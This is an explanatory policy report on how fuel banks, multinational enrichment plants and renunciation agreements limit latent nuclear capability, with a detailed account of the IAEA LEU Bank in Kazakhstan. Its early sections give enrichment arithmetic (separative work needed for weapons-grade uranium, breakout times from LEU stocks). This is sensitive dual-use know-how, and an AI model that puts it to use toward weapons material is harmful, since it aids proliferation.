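# Fuel banks, multinational enrichment plants and renunciation agreements as limits on latent nuclear capability

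## How a civilian fuel plant brings a country close to a bomb

Most nuclear power reactors run on enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily and releases energy. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors, and the same machines can raise it to about 90 percent, which is weapons grade. A country with its own enrichment plant therefore has latent capability, or latency, meaning that it could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly from civilian technology even if it has not decided to build one. Governments have tried four ways of reducing latency while keeping nuclear electricity available to every country: guaranteed reserves of fuel, enrichment plants that several countries own together, limits on who may buy the technology, and agreements in which a state gives up enrichment.

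### From ore to reactor fuel

Uranium passes through several factories before it reaches a reactor. A mill near the mine crushes the ore and extracts a powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant combines the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas at modest temperatures. An enrichment plant splits the gas into two streams, a small one richer in uranium-235 (the product) and a much larger one poorer in it (the tails). A fabrication plant then turns the product into solid uranium oxide, presses it into pellets and seals them in metal rods. Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium with 20 percent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU).

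Spent fuel offers a second route to a bomb. A running reactor converts some of its uranium into plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the spent fuel, yielding weapon material without enrichment. Agreements that restrict enrichment usually restrict reprocessing too, but enrichment has become harder to control. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that the gas centrifuge is particularly well suited to producing a first weapon and is also the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, so nobody is going to abandon it.

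A centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins very fast. The two main isotopes of uranium are chemically identical, so the machine separates them by weight, which differs by little more than one percent. Heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. A slow circulation of the gas then carries the lighter ones to the top and the heavier ones to the bottom, where separate pipes draw them off. One machine achieves little because its throughput is only milligrams per second and its separation factor is typically 1.2 to 1.5. This factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the product divided by the same ratio in the waste. Operators therefore join machines into a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow.

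Centrifuge cascades are short and hold very little gas. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, needed an enormous number of stages because its separation factor was at most 1.004. Even first-generation centrifuges reach weapons grade in 30 to 40 stages, according to Wood and colleagues, and each machine holds only a few grams of gas, which it can flush out in less than an hour. An operator who feeds a fuel cascade's product back into it can begin moving towards highly enriched uranium within days. Re-piping the machines into a longer, narrower cascade takes weeks or months but is more efficient.

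Any centrifuge that can enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. The physicist Paul Dirac derived a formula for the most separation work a single centrifuge can do. The limit depends on the length of the rotor, the speed of its wall, the temperature and the physical properties of the gas, but not on how enriched the gas already is.

### Counting the work

The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and uses them both to price the service and to state the size of a plant. The cost of a job is simply the price of one unit times the number of units, as course notes from MIT put it. The unit has the dimensions of mass, in kilograms, although it stands for effort. For a plant that takes in feed *F* and splits it into product *P* and waste *W*, with uranium-235 shares $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$, the definition is

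$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

*V* is the "value function". It is zero for a fifty-fifty mixture and rises steeply as the mixture approaches purity in either component. Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces it to an unpublished 1941 paper by Dirac and to work by Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls the following year. Fuchs and Peierls began with the change in entropy when a mixture separates slightly. They then divided by *x*(1−*x*), which measures how many pairs of molecules are unlike, arguing that effort spent on like pairs is wasted. This makes the second derivative of *V* equal to 1/[*x*²(1−*x*)²]. Bernstein writes that he does not see why an argument about pairs should apply to a centrifuge, which works on molecules one at a time. He also warns that *V* gives the minimum work, and that real machines need more. The unit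 is still useful despite these limitations.

Take one kilogram of 4.5 percent LEU made from natural uranium (0.711 percent), with the tails leaving at 0.3 percent. No uranium-235 disappears on the way through, so the feed per kilogram of product is

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W} = \frac{4.5 - 0.3}{0.711 - 0.3} \approx 10.22$$

and the waste is 9.22 kilograms. The value function is 2.78 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. The work comes to 2.78 + 53.21 − 49.76, or about 6.2 SWU. A reactor of one gigawatt needs about 20 tonnes of such fuel a year, so a plant that serves one reactor needs a capacity of about 125,000 SWU a year and about 200 tonnes of natural uranium to feed it.

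If the product is instead enriched to 90 percent, with all other assumptions unchanged, each kilogram requires 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU. If a bomb needs roughly 25 kilograms, its uranium requires about 4,800 SWU. The plant built for one reactor could therefore make enough for about 25 bombs a year. Wood and colleagues similarly estimate that a plant fueling a single commercial reactor could supply dozens of weapons a year.

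This compares a year of making fuel with a year of making bomb material from natural uranium. A plant that has been running for a while could make bomb material faster, because it has LEU in stock and most of the enrichment work has already been done. The next table applies the same formula to different starting materials.

| Starting material | Tails | SWU per kg of 90 percent uranium | Share of the work from natural uranium |
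|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 193 | 100% |
| 4.5 percent LEU | 0.3% | 60 | 31% |
| 4.5 percent LEU | 1.0% | 41 | 21% |
| 4.5 percent LEU | 1.5% | 35 | 18% |
| 20 percent uranium | 1.0% | 14 | 7% |

Roughly a fifth of the enrichment work remains, depending on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the tails. Stripping the tails to 0.3 percent makes little sense when the feed is LEU, since tails at 1 percent are still richer than natural uranium and can go back into the plant later. Bernstein makes the general point in *Another Dirac* (2010) that when uranium hexafluoride is plentiful, leaving more uranium-235 in the waste can be worthwhile because it saves work.

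Enriching uranium to 4.5 percent takes four-fifths of the work of reaching 90 percent, because the work lies in processing large amounts of material. In natural uranium about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, and in 4.5 percent LEU about one in 22, so the plant has already removed most of the material it needs to remove. Bernstein compares this to looking for needles in a haystack, which get easier to see as the hay is cleared away. The later stages are numerous but narrow, because so little material is left to pass through them.

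The plant built for one reactor would need about two weeks to make its first 25 kilograms from natural uranium and about three days from LEU. A single year's reload of 20 tonnes, if it had not yet gone to the fuel fabricator, would hold enough for some 30 bombs. These are ideal figures that leave out the changeover. Wood and colleagues modelled a less ideal plant of 5,904 early Pakistani-type machines, the kind Iran was installing at the time. Starting from natural uranium and recycling the product, it made about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. Re-piping about a third of the machines for the final stage of enrichment raised that to over 90. With 3.5 percent LEU as feed, a third of the machines made 90 kilograms a year and the full plant made three times as much. Starting from LEU instead of natural uranium therefore tripled output in their model, compared with a nearly fivefold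 gain in the ideal figures.

### What latency consists of

Breakout time, the usual measure of latency, is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. It covers only part of latency, which has four components: the material already in stock, the plant that can enrich it further, the know-how to build and run such a plant, and a working weapon design. Each can change independently of the others, as has happened in Iran, which has had more combinations of them than any other country.

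According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment capacity and limited its stock to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent. These limits were meant to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least a decade. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week". Much of the fall came from Iran's stock, which included several hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Enriching uranium to just 20 percent takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

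Know-how is harder to restrict. State Department officials judged that a return to the old limits would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not back to a full year, because its engineers had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges. Neither an agreement nor bombing can remove that knowledge. US and Iranian officials say that Iran has not resumed enriching uranium after the US and Israeli strikes of June 2025 and those that began in February 2026, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, assesses that its stock of enriched uranium is still in the country. Iran's foreign minister says the stock is under rubble. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how far the strikes set back Iran's ability to make a weapon.

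The fourth component, weapon design, involves no enrichment. A bomb of the type Iran once studied needs a core of cast and machined uranium metal, and a shell of explosive that squeezes the core evenly from all sides. US officials in 2015 and 2022 thought Iran would need about a year for these steps, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said "several months" in 2023. If a state can work on the design while it enriches, the slower of the two determines how soon it could have a bomb. In 2015 each would have taken about a year. By 2025 the material would have been ready in days, leaving design as the last barrier. This is worrying because design work needs little space and inspectors who count uranium have no particular reason to come across it.

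### What the treaty forbids and permits

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into five nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a bomb before 1967, and all other members. Three articles in the treaty text kept by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) bear directly on latent nuclear capability.

Article II bars states without nuclear weapons from manufacturing or otherwise acquiring them, receiving them from anyone, or seeking help in making them. It does not mention enrichment or define "manufacture", so the point at which preparation becomes a breach is open to argument. Article III requires the same states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and forbids every party to export such material, or equipment for making it, to them without safeguards. Article IV says that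 nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy, including "research, production and use". Every party has this right equally, but only while its conduct is "in conformity with Articles I and II". Article IV also requires all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how.

The right to nuclear energy in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can be read narrowly, to exclude enrichment, or broadly, to include it. The narrow reading relies on the text, which never mentions enrichment and makes the right conditional on keeping the promise not to seek weapons. On this reading, a state whose conduct casts doubt on that promise cannot simply invoke the right. The broad reading relies on the word "production" in the article and on the fact that the common type of power reactor needs enriched fuel. On this reading,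 a right that excluded enrichment would leave its holders dependent on the states that already enrich.

An expert group that the IAEA convened in 2004 read Article IV broadly. In the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), the group wrote that the drafters meant to prevent reinterpretations that would restrict peaceful technology, and that a party in good standing faces no legal barrier to running its whole fuel cycle nationally. The right depends on keeping to Articles I and II. The members served in a personal capacity, so this is expert opinion and binds nobody. But the group's purpose was to find alternatives to national plants, which makes its concession more telling. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against proliferation and strongly opposes enrichment in Saudi Arabia, also accepts that the country can legally enrich under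 the treaty as long as safeguards apply.

The dispute is therefore less about the wording of the law than about the bargain behind it. The states without weapons gave up the right to have them, and in return the others promised to help with nuclear energy and, under Article VI, to negotiate towards disarmament. The expert group reported that many of the states without weapons thought neither promise was being kept. Wood and colleagues noticed the same weariness and describe states that oppose both nuclear weapons and a control system they regard as unfair. A government with this view sees a request to give up enrichment as a second concession, when it has not received what it was promised for the first.

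The dispute has worsened since. The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it, and the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure chiefly to a paragraph on Iran's non-compliance, which would also have said that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The US representative complained at the close that Iran had enriched uranium "to levels with no civilian purpose", according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* argues more broadly that states no longer treat the treaty's obligations as parts of one deal.

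### Safeguards and what they can catch

The IAEA uses safeguards, which are accounting and inspections, to try to detect diversion of nuclear material. A state declares how much material it has and where it keeps it, and inspectors check its records against the actual material. The inspectors have no power to stop a diversion. According to Wood and colleagues, safeguards are meant to deter diversion by detecting it early enough for governments to intervene.

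In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq and North Korea had pursued weapons while under ordinary safeguards, partly at sites inspectors had no reason to visit. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement finalised in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access. Ordinary inspections cover only sites where nuclear material is present, according to the Arms Control Association. The Protocol adds sites without any, such as centrifuge workshops and research laboratories, as well as uranium mines, whose ore does not count as nuclear material. It lets inspectors visit at short notice, requires the state to report research and relevant imports, and allows environmental sampling over wide areas. It also gives inspectors a way to get into undeclared sites when they find inconsistencies. By the Association's count, 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear community, have ratified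 an Additional Protocol. Iran applied the Protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in 2021.

The Protocol helps most in finding hidden plants, and centrifuge plants are easy to hide. Wood and colleagues estimate that they use about as much electricity per square metre as a food service business, while gaseous diffusion plants use some sixty times as much. Leaks from centrifuge plants are too faint to detect from more than a few kilometres away. Inspectors who can visit the workshops that make rotors, or track unenriched uranium hexafluoride, have a better chance of noticing that some of it has gone missing.

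Better inspection helps much less when a state openly turns a declared plant to making weapons material. Inspectors would see it happen, but governments may then have a fortnight or less to act. A state can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice under Article X and keep its plant. Wood and colleagues suggest storing enriched uranium away from the plant and in oxide form, which would deny the owner the head start of beginning with low-enriched uranium. They add that this works only for small plants, because a large one can quickly produce enough material for a bomb even from natural uranium.

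If safeguards cannot make a large national enrichment plant safe, the remaining option is to have fewer such plants. This is difficult because governments can justify them on civilian grounds. Buying enrichment abroad is usually cheaper, but Wood and colleagues calculate that even a national plant operating at three times the market price would add less than 10 percent to the cost of nuclear electricity. A government can reasonably describe that extra cost as insurance against losing its foreign supply.

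### Four schemes and the 2005 menu

The four schemes go after different components of latency.

A fuel bank, such as the IAEA's, is a reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU) from which a state may buy if its normal supply stops for non-commercial reasons. It is meant to remove the argument that a country needs its own enrichment plant as insurance. A multinational plant is one that no single government controls, and the standard precedent is the British, Dutch and German company Urenco. If the plant is run as a "black box", a host or co-owner receives the enriched uranium without access to the technology used to make it. Limits on who may buy enrichment technology, such as the non-binding rules of the 48 exporting states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, are meant to keep both plants and know-how from spreading to new countries. In a renunciation agreement, a state promises not to enrich uranium,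 usually in exchange for nuclear trade. This rules out both an enrichment plant and a home-made stock of enriched uranium for as long as the state keeps its promise.

None of the four addresses weapon design. They also do little about know-how that a country already has, which is one reason to expect them to work better on countries new to enrichment than on those already running centrifuges.

The most complete official survey of such schemes is still the expert group's report of 2005, known by its document number, INFCIRC/640. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had proposed allowing weapon-usable material in civilian programmes only under multilateral control. The group he appointed to study the options drew on 26 states and met over seven months under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, as ElBaradei recounts in his foreword to the IAEA's book edition. It judged every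 arrangement on two counts: how well it guards against proliferation, and how reliably it supplies fuel. It recommended five approaches, to be introduced gradually:

1. Strengthen the existing market through long-term contracts with government backing, including fuel leasing, offers to take back spent fuel, and commercial fuel banks.
2. Develop international supply guarantees with the IAEA taking part, for instance as administrator of a fuel bank.
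3. Encourage owners of existing national plants to convert them voluntarily to multinational ones.
4. Create new multinational plants, especially regional ones, through joint ownership, rights to a share of the output, or joint management.
5. If nuclear power expands a great deal, move towards a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral arrangements, by region or by continent.

The list runs roughly from the easiest option to the most ambitious, and the group was candid about the weak points. It found that the enrichment market already did most of what a guarantee would do. One Finnish power station, for example, had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies within two years. Among the risks of a shared plant, the group listed breakout, in which the host country could expel the foreign staff, leave the NPT and run the machines alone. It also acknowledged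 that earlier efforts at multilateral cooperation, including several international studies in the 1970s and 1980s, had produced nothing tangible.

The IAEA's experts said that a compulsory rule confining enrichment to multinational plants would change the scope of Article IV. They thought states without nuclear weapons would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to every state and the nuclear-weapon states had first taken further steps towards disarmament. All five approaches are therefore voluntary. In return for a supply guarantee, a state would accept the Additional Protocol and give up building or running sensitive plants, at least for the length of the supply contract. The group left open how much enrichment research the state could continue during that time.

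## Fuel banks: how they work and whether anyone has used them

The expert group of 2005 expected that, in return for a guaranteed fuel supply, a state would accept the Additional Protocol and do without enrichment, at least while the supply contract ran. The fuel banks that followed dropped both conditions. The best known is the IAEA LEU Bank, a store of low-enriched uranium in eastern Kazakhstan from which member states can buy if their normal supply fails. Russia and the United States keep their own reserves, and Britain designed a supply guarantee that involves no stored uranium.

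### From pledge to stockpile

Between 2005 and 2007, governments, companies and private groups proposed a dozen schemes for assuring countries of nuclear fuel, according to Yudin (2011) in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a volume from the UN's disarmament research institute. One of them became the IAEA bank. Its first money came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, which in September 2006 offered the IAEA $50 million towards a stockpile that the agency would own. The investor Warren Buffett backed the offer. It depended on the IAEA approving the stockpile and its member states adding $100 million in cash or uranium, both within two years. NTI left the location, the structure and the terms of access to the IAEA and its members.

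Donors pledged the money for the fuel bank before the IAEA approved it. The United States pledged about $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 met the target, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010). But the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors could not agree, and NTI extended its deadline three times.

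The Board considered the NTI plan and a rival Russian one in June 2009 but approved neither, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. That November, Russia forced a vote on its own reserve and won 23 to 8, with three abstentions. On 3 December 2010, the Board approved the IAEA bank by 28 votes to none. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent.

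The country-by-country list in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, which Horner compiled from diplomats and press reports, suggests that the second vote did not reflect a change of heart. None of the eight countries that opposed the Russian reserve voted for the IAEA bank. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board, Pakistan stayed away, and Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained. India and Kenya switched from abstention to support. A European diplomat told Horner that the Board's new membership and a lot of American lobbying had helped.

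The objections came mostly from developing countries and concerned rights more than money. Some members argued that worries about proliferation must not restrict any state's right to develop every part of nuclear technology. They also objected to calling enrichment and reprocessing "sensitive", and the IAEA's staff replied that the Board had used the term in earlier decisions. Yudin also lists suspicions that the supplier countries wanted to corner the market and that fuel banks would add a second layer of discrimination to a treaty that already divides its members into two classes. Iran, which was not on the Board, also objected.

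Only Kazakhstan had offered to host the bank. In December 2011 the IAEA confirmed that the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in the eastern city of Ust-Kamenogorsk, was a suitable site, but the two sides did not sign a host agreement until 27 August 2015. In the meantime, according to *Union contribution to the establishment and the secure management*, the annex to a 2016 EU decision on funding, the IAEA sent several missions to check the plant's earthquake safety, physical protection and transport arrangements, as well as Kazakhstan's regulations.

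A fuel bank needed legal protection as well as a suitable building, because a host that could seize the uranium or block its export would be one more supplier able to cut a customer off. Zoryana Vovchok, an IAEA official who wrote one of the two studies in Yudin's volume, expected the agreement with the host to resemble the one that protects the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, with immunity from confiscation and from limits on import and export. Vovchok also wanted a host with no nuclear weapons and with a working fuel plant that could empty and refill any cylinder that deteriorated.

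The storage building opened in August 2017, and in 2018 the IAEA signed contracts with two suppliers. The French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders on 17 October 2019, and Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom delivered the other 28 on 10 December. Kazatomprom had mined its uranium in Kazakhstan and had it enriched in Russia. The IAEA counts the bank as operational from the first delivery, though some press accounts use the date of the second.

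The 60 cylinders hold 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 61 tonnes of uranium. At 20 tonnes a year, that is enough to fuel one large reactor for about three years.

Donors pay for the whole IAEA bank, because the Board ruled out using the IAEA's regular budget. Their $150 million covers the purchase, the building and about 20 years of operation, according to AKIpress' *IAEA LEU Bank becomes operational with delivery of low enriched uranium* (2019). The current funding estimate runs to 2036. In January 2010, the IAEA's staff thought the same sum would only cover buying and delivering 60 to 80 tonnes.

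### How a state would withdraw fuel

Only an IAEA member state can request fuel from the bank, and only for a nuclear power plant. The state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, covering all its peaceful nuclear material and not just selected sites. This excludes India, which has opened only some of its reactors to inspection. When India voted for the bank, it said it hoped to take part as a supplier. The IAEA's most recent safeguards report must also have found that the state diverted no declared material, and the IAEA Board must not be considering any safeguards issue concerning the state. According to NTI, the state does not need an Additional Protocol.

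The next condition limits which interruptions of supply qualify. The 2009 proposal restricted the bank to disruptions "not related to technical or commercial considerations", so it would have covered an embargo but not a price dispute or a breakdown at an enrichment plant. The IAEA's current published criteria are vaguer. They require "exceptional circumstances" that affect the availability or transfer of the uranium, and the state must have been unable to get it from the market, from another government or by any other means. A long breakdown at a major plant might conceivably qualify under this wording.

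The Director General of the IAEA decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. The Board does not vote, because its members may include the governments that stopped the supply. Anton Khlopkov, a Russian analyst, gives this reason in Yudin's volume when discussing the Russian reserve, which has the same rule.

A Director General may not be able to judge such a case. A 2009 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, objected that the IAEA does not know the commercial terms of fuel contracts and has no competence to rule on who broke them. The rules for the Russian reserve reduce this difficulty by requiring only that the claim have evidence that supports it on its face and that no clear information contradict it. The Board also keeps some indirect influence. An open safeguards issue disqualifies a state, so governments that wanted to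 stop a sale could try to put one on the agenda.

If the Director General approves, the state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank before any fuel moves. These terms are stricter than those Nuclear Engineering International reported when the bank was new, under which the buyer would pay the market price and the IAEA would spend the proceeds on replacements. The bank now offers access to fuel without protection against high prices, and the buyer carries the risk that replacements cost more than the market price, which is quite likely in a crisis.

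The Ulba plant then prepares the cylinders, and they leave by train for a factory that can turn the uranium into fuel. Inspectors recertify the cylinders at set intervals so that they remain legal to transport. The supply agreement allows the state to use the uranium only as power reactor fuel. The state needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on to another country.

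Replenishing the stock is the last step and probably the slowest. The IAEA signed the contracts for the original stock in 2018 and received the final cylinders in December 2019. If one state took the whole stock, a second state with the same problem could face a similar wait.

Under the Board's founding document, countries can buy from the bank without giving up enrichment, and they may keep their own fuel plants or build new ones. Early versions of several fuel bank proposals did ask for renunciation, and Horner traces much of the later suspicion to them. Supporters of the bank therefore had to drop the one term that would have limited latency directly, leaving only the incentive of a reliable backup supply.

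This also means that a country with centrifuges could in principle buy from the bank. If enriched further, the whole stock would be enough for about 90 bombs, based on the figures used earlier for a reactor's yearly reload. That figure overstates the risk, because inspectors would track the material and the cylinders go to a fuel factory. A buyer without its own fuel factory receives finished fuel assemblies and never holds the gas that centrifuges need.

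### The Russian, American and British guarantees

Russia's reserve at Angarsk in Siberia is older and larger than the IAEA's. An agreement signed in March 2010 commits Russia to keeping 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride there, at least a third of it enriched to 4.95 percent. Russia finished filling the store that November. World Nuclear News' *Approval for Russia's fuel bank* equates this to two first loads for new reactors or about six reloads. By the measure used above for the Kazakh stock, it would be closer to four years' fuel for a large reactor. The IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve* (2010) valued the reserve at about $250 million.

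Russia pays for everything, including the inspections. The arrangement was cheap to set up because Russia already had the uranium. Khlopkov puts the cost of preparing the storage site at about $1 million and yearly upkeep at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

To use the reserve, a state applies to the Director General, who notifies Russia. Russia has promised to issue the necessary licences and bring the cylinders to the port of St Petersburg. There the IAEA takes ownership and transfers it to the buyer almost at once, an arrangement the agency insisted on to limit its liability for accidents. The price is the average spot price published before delivery. As with the Kazakh bank, a state may buy from the reserve even if it runs its own enrichment plant.

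The main weakness is that the uranium belongs to Russia and sits on Russian soil until it reaches the port. If Russia withheld a licence, the IAEA could protest but could not deliver the uranium. Russia can also end the agreement at any time by giving a year's notice.

The American Assured Fuel Supply began with a US offer in Vienna in September 2005. The US Department of Energy owns the reserve and stocked it with about 230 tonnes of LEU, made by diluting surplus weapons uranium. The US government decides on any release, and a foreign buyer's country needs a 123 agreement, the nuclear cooperation agreement that US law requires for significant nuclear exports. Khlopkov says the original offer, unlike the Russian reserve, would have restricted a participant's right to develop enrichment.

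Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance relies on a government promise instead of a fuel stock. The model agreement appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). A supplier state, a recipient state and the IAEA sign it alongside an ordinary enrichment contract. The supplier's government promises not to revoke the export licence for political reasons, and the licence is annexed to the agreement. The recipient must belong to the NPT and meet safeguards conditions like those of the Kazakh bank. The agreement lasts up to three years, and its sponsors expected it to cost the parties little or nothing.

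The supplier gives up little by making this promise, partly because the exceptions are wide. It may still suspend the licence where its international obligations or its own published export standards require it, and may then also demand the return of uranium already delivered. A government that wanted to cut a customer off for political reasons would probably use sanctions or a change in export policy, which the exceptions allow. The guarantee does protect a buyer from a decision that has no basis in published rules.

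| | IAEA LEU Bank | Angarsk reserve | American Assured Fuel Supply | British Nuclear Fuel Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | IAEA | Russia, until the port of St Petersburg | US Department of Energy | No stock; a government promise |
| Size | 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | About 230 tonnes of LEU | Whatever the supply contract covers |
| Trigger | Exceptional circumstances, and no other source | A disruption with no technical or commercial cause | A disruption that the US government accepts as genuine | None; the promise applies from the start |
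| Who decides | Director General | Director General, then Russian licences | US government | Supplier government; the Director General confirms eligibility |
| Main conditions | Comprehensive safeguards and a clean record | Comprehensive safeguards and a clean record | A 123 agreement | NPT membership, comprehensive safeguards and a clean record |

The IAEA's planners saw these schemes as layers. A state would rely first on the ordinary market, then on promises from suppliers and their governments, and finally on a physical reserve if those promises failed. In principle, a state with a British-style guarantee could still draw on the reserve in Kazakhstan if the guarantee failed.

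### No known withdrawals

Nobody appears to have used any of the reserves. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports the Ulba plant's statement that it had received no request for the IAEA's uranium since December 2019. The article dates the statement to 21 August but gives no year. The bank still held 90 tonnes in 2026, according to The Times of Central Asia, which is consistent with no later withdrawal. No withdrawal from the Russian or American reserve is publicly known either.

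The lack of orders is weak evidence that the bank has failed. The IAEA's staff described it in 2010 as "designed to be used rarely", and, like fire insurance, it can be worth having even if it is never used. The better test is whether any country decided against building an enrichment plant because the bank existed, and the lack of orders cannot settle that.

Another possible explanation for the lack of customers is that the event the bank insures against may hardly ever happen. John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, made this point when the Board approved the plan. According to World Nuclear News, he said nobody had yet described a case in which governments deny fuel to a country that keeps its commitments, then supply that country through the IAEA. The objection is strongest against the British guarantee, which relies on the supplier's goodwill.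 It is weaker against the stock in Kazakhstan because the IAEA already owns that uranium, though governments can still interfere after the cylinders leave the store.

In May 2026 Kazakhstan said it was open to taking Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). The Times of Central Asia treats the fuel bank Kazakhstan hosts as the main proof that the country could manage this.

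### From cylinder to reactor

Before a power plant can use uranium hexafluoride, a fabrication plant has to make it into fuel rods and bundle the rods into assemblies that fit the particular reactor. Soviet-designed VVER reactors take hexagonal assemblies, while most Western pressurized-water reactors take square ones. A regulator also has to license each design, so an operator that loses its usual manufacturer may need years to qualify another.

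None of the four guarantees covers making the uranium into fuel rods. Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, pointed out in its report on the 2010 vote that a country receiving uranium from a reserve has no assurance that one of the few makers of fuel rods would agree to process it. A government that wanted to stop another country's reactor could withhold the fuel assemblies without cutting off enriched uranium. Many countries new to nuclear power buy their fuel from the company that built the reactor, so they are more exposed to that threat than to a shortage of enriched uranium.

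The planners knew that a uranium reserve would not supply finished fuel. An IAEA presentation of the three-layer system shows fuel assemblies as a separate problem, and the British proposal mentions that a similar promise might one day cover fabrication. A reserve of assemblies would be much harder to arrange than one of uranium because each assembly fits only one type of reactor, so the IAEA would need a separate stock for each design. A cylinder of uranium hexafluoride can supply many types, which makes the bank useful to more countries, but less useful to each in an emergency because the uranium must still be made into fuel.

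Transport is the other weak point. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the IAEA's transit agreements for the bank are with Russia and China. *Fully Stocked and Operational*, an IAEA article by Jawerth, reports that Orano's cylinders took more than four weeks to travel by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Ust-Kamenogorsk. The official in charge said the trip gave the agency confidence that it could use the same route for a delivery, but that was before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia and China, the two governments best placed to delay a shipment, are both nuclear-weapon states that sell enrichment.

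A buyer has to satisfy the Director General, sign and pay, wait for the uranium to travel by train and ship, and then wait for a factory to make it into fuel. Reactors refuel only every 12 to 18 months, so an operator that applies early might get its fuel in time, but one that waits until its last reload is due probably would not.

### The market since 2022

The designers of fuel banks imagined a supplier suddenly cutting off a small customer. The invasion of Ukraine led to a political disruption of the enrichment market that hardly resembled this case, because after 2022 mostly customers moved to cut off the supplier, and they gave themselves years to do it. The United States banned imports of Russian LEU from August 2024, with waivers possible until the end of 2027. Russia responded that November by restricting its own exports to the United States. This was closer to what the designers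 had imagined, but the customer was the country with the most reactors in the world.

A country that gives up Russian fuel by choice would have trouble meeting the bank's criteria, because it would have to show that it could not get enriched uranium anywhere else. That would be hard to show as long as Western plants have some to sell, even at a very high price. The Carnegie Endowment's concern about judging the cause of a disruption would also be harder to resolve, because the Director General would have to decide whether a government's own import ban counts as an exceptional circumstance.

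In any case, the amounts are far too small for a country with many reactors. Ukraine had 15 power reactors when the war began, and the whole IAEA bank would have kept them in fuel for about ten weeks. The bank was never a strategic reserve for the industry. A US official told Horner in 2010 that it was for countries whose nuclear programmes were "just starting out". It could fuel a single reactor for three years, which is a great deal for a country that has only one.

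Relieving a shortage of this kind requires new enrichment plants, which depend on investors. The EFI Foundation's *Fuel Supply for Nuclear Energy Production* (2024) estimates that producers would need to trust that import restrictions will last about ten years, perhaps more, to recover the cost of replacing Russian capacity. Governments have begun to offer commitments of that length. In December 2024 the US Department of Energy selected Urenco's American arm for a ten-year contract to supply LEU from new domestic capacity (Urenco 2024). Such contracts resemble long-term supply with government backing, the first and least ambitious of the expert group's five approaches.

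The war has also made the existing reserves less useful. A country that fears a Russian cut-off gains little from a reserve that Russia owns, stores and has to license for export. The IAEA's bank is a better safeguard because the agency owns the stock, but Russia enriched 28 of its 60 cylinders. If a buyer wanted an American factory to make its fuel, the US import ban could block those cylinders, and no waiver would be available after 2027.

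## Enrichment plants owned by several countries

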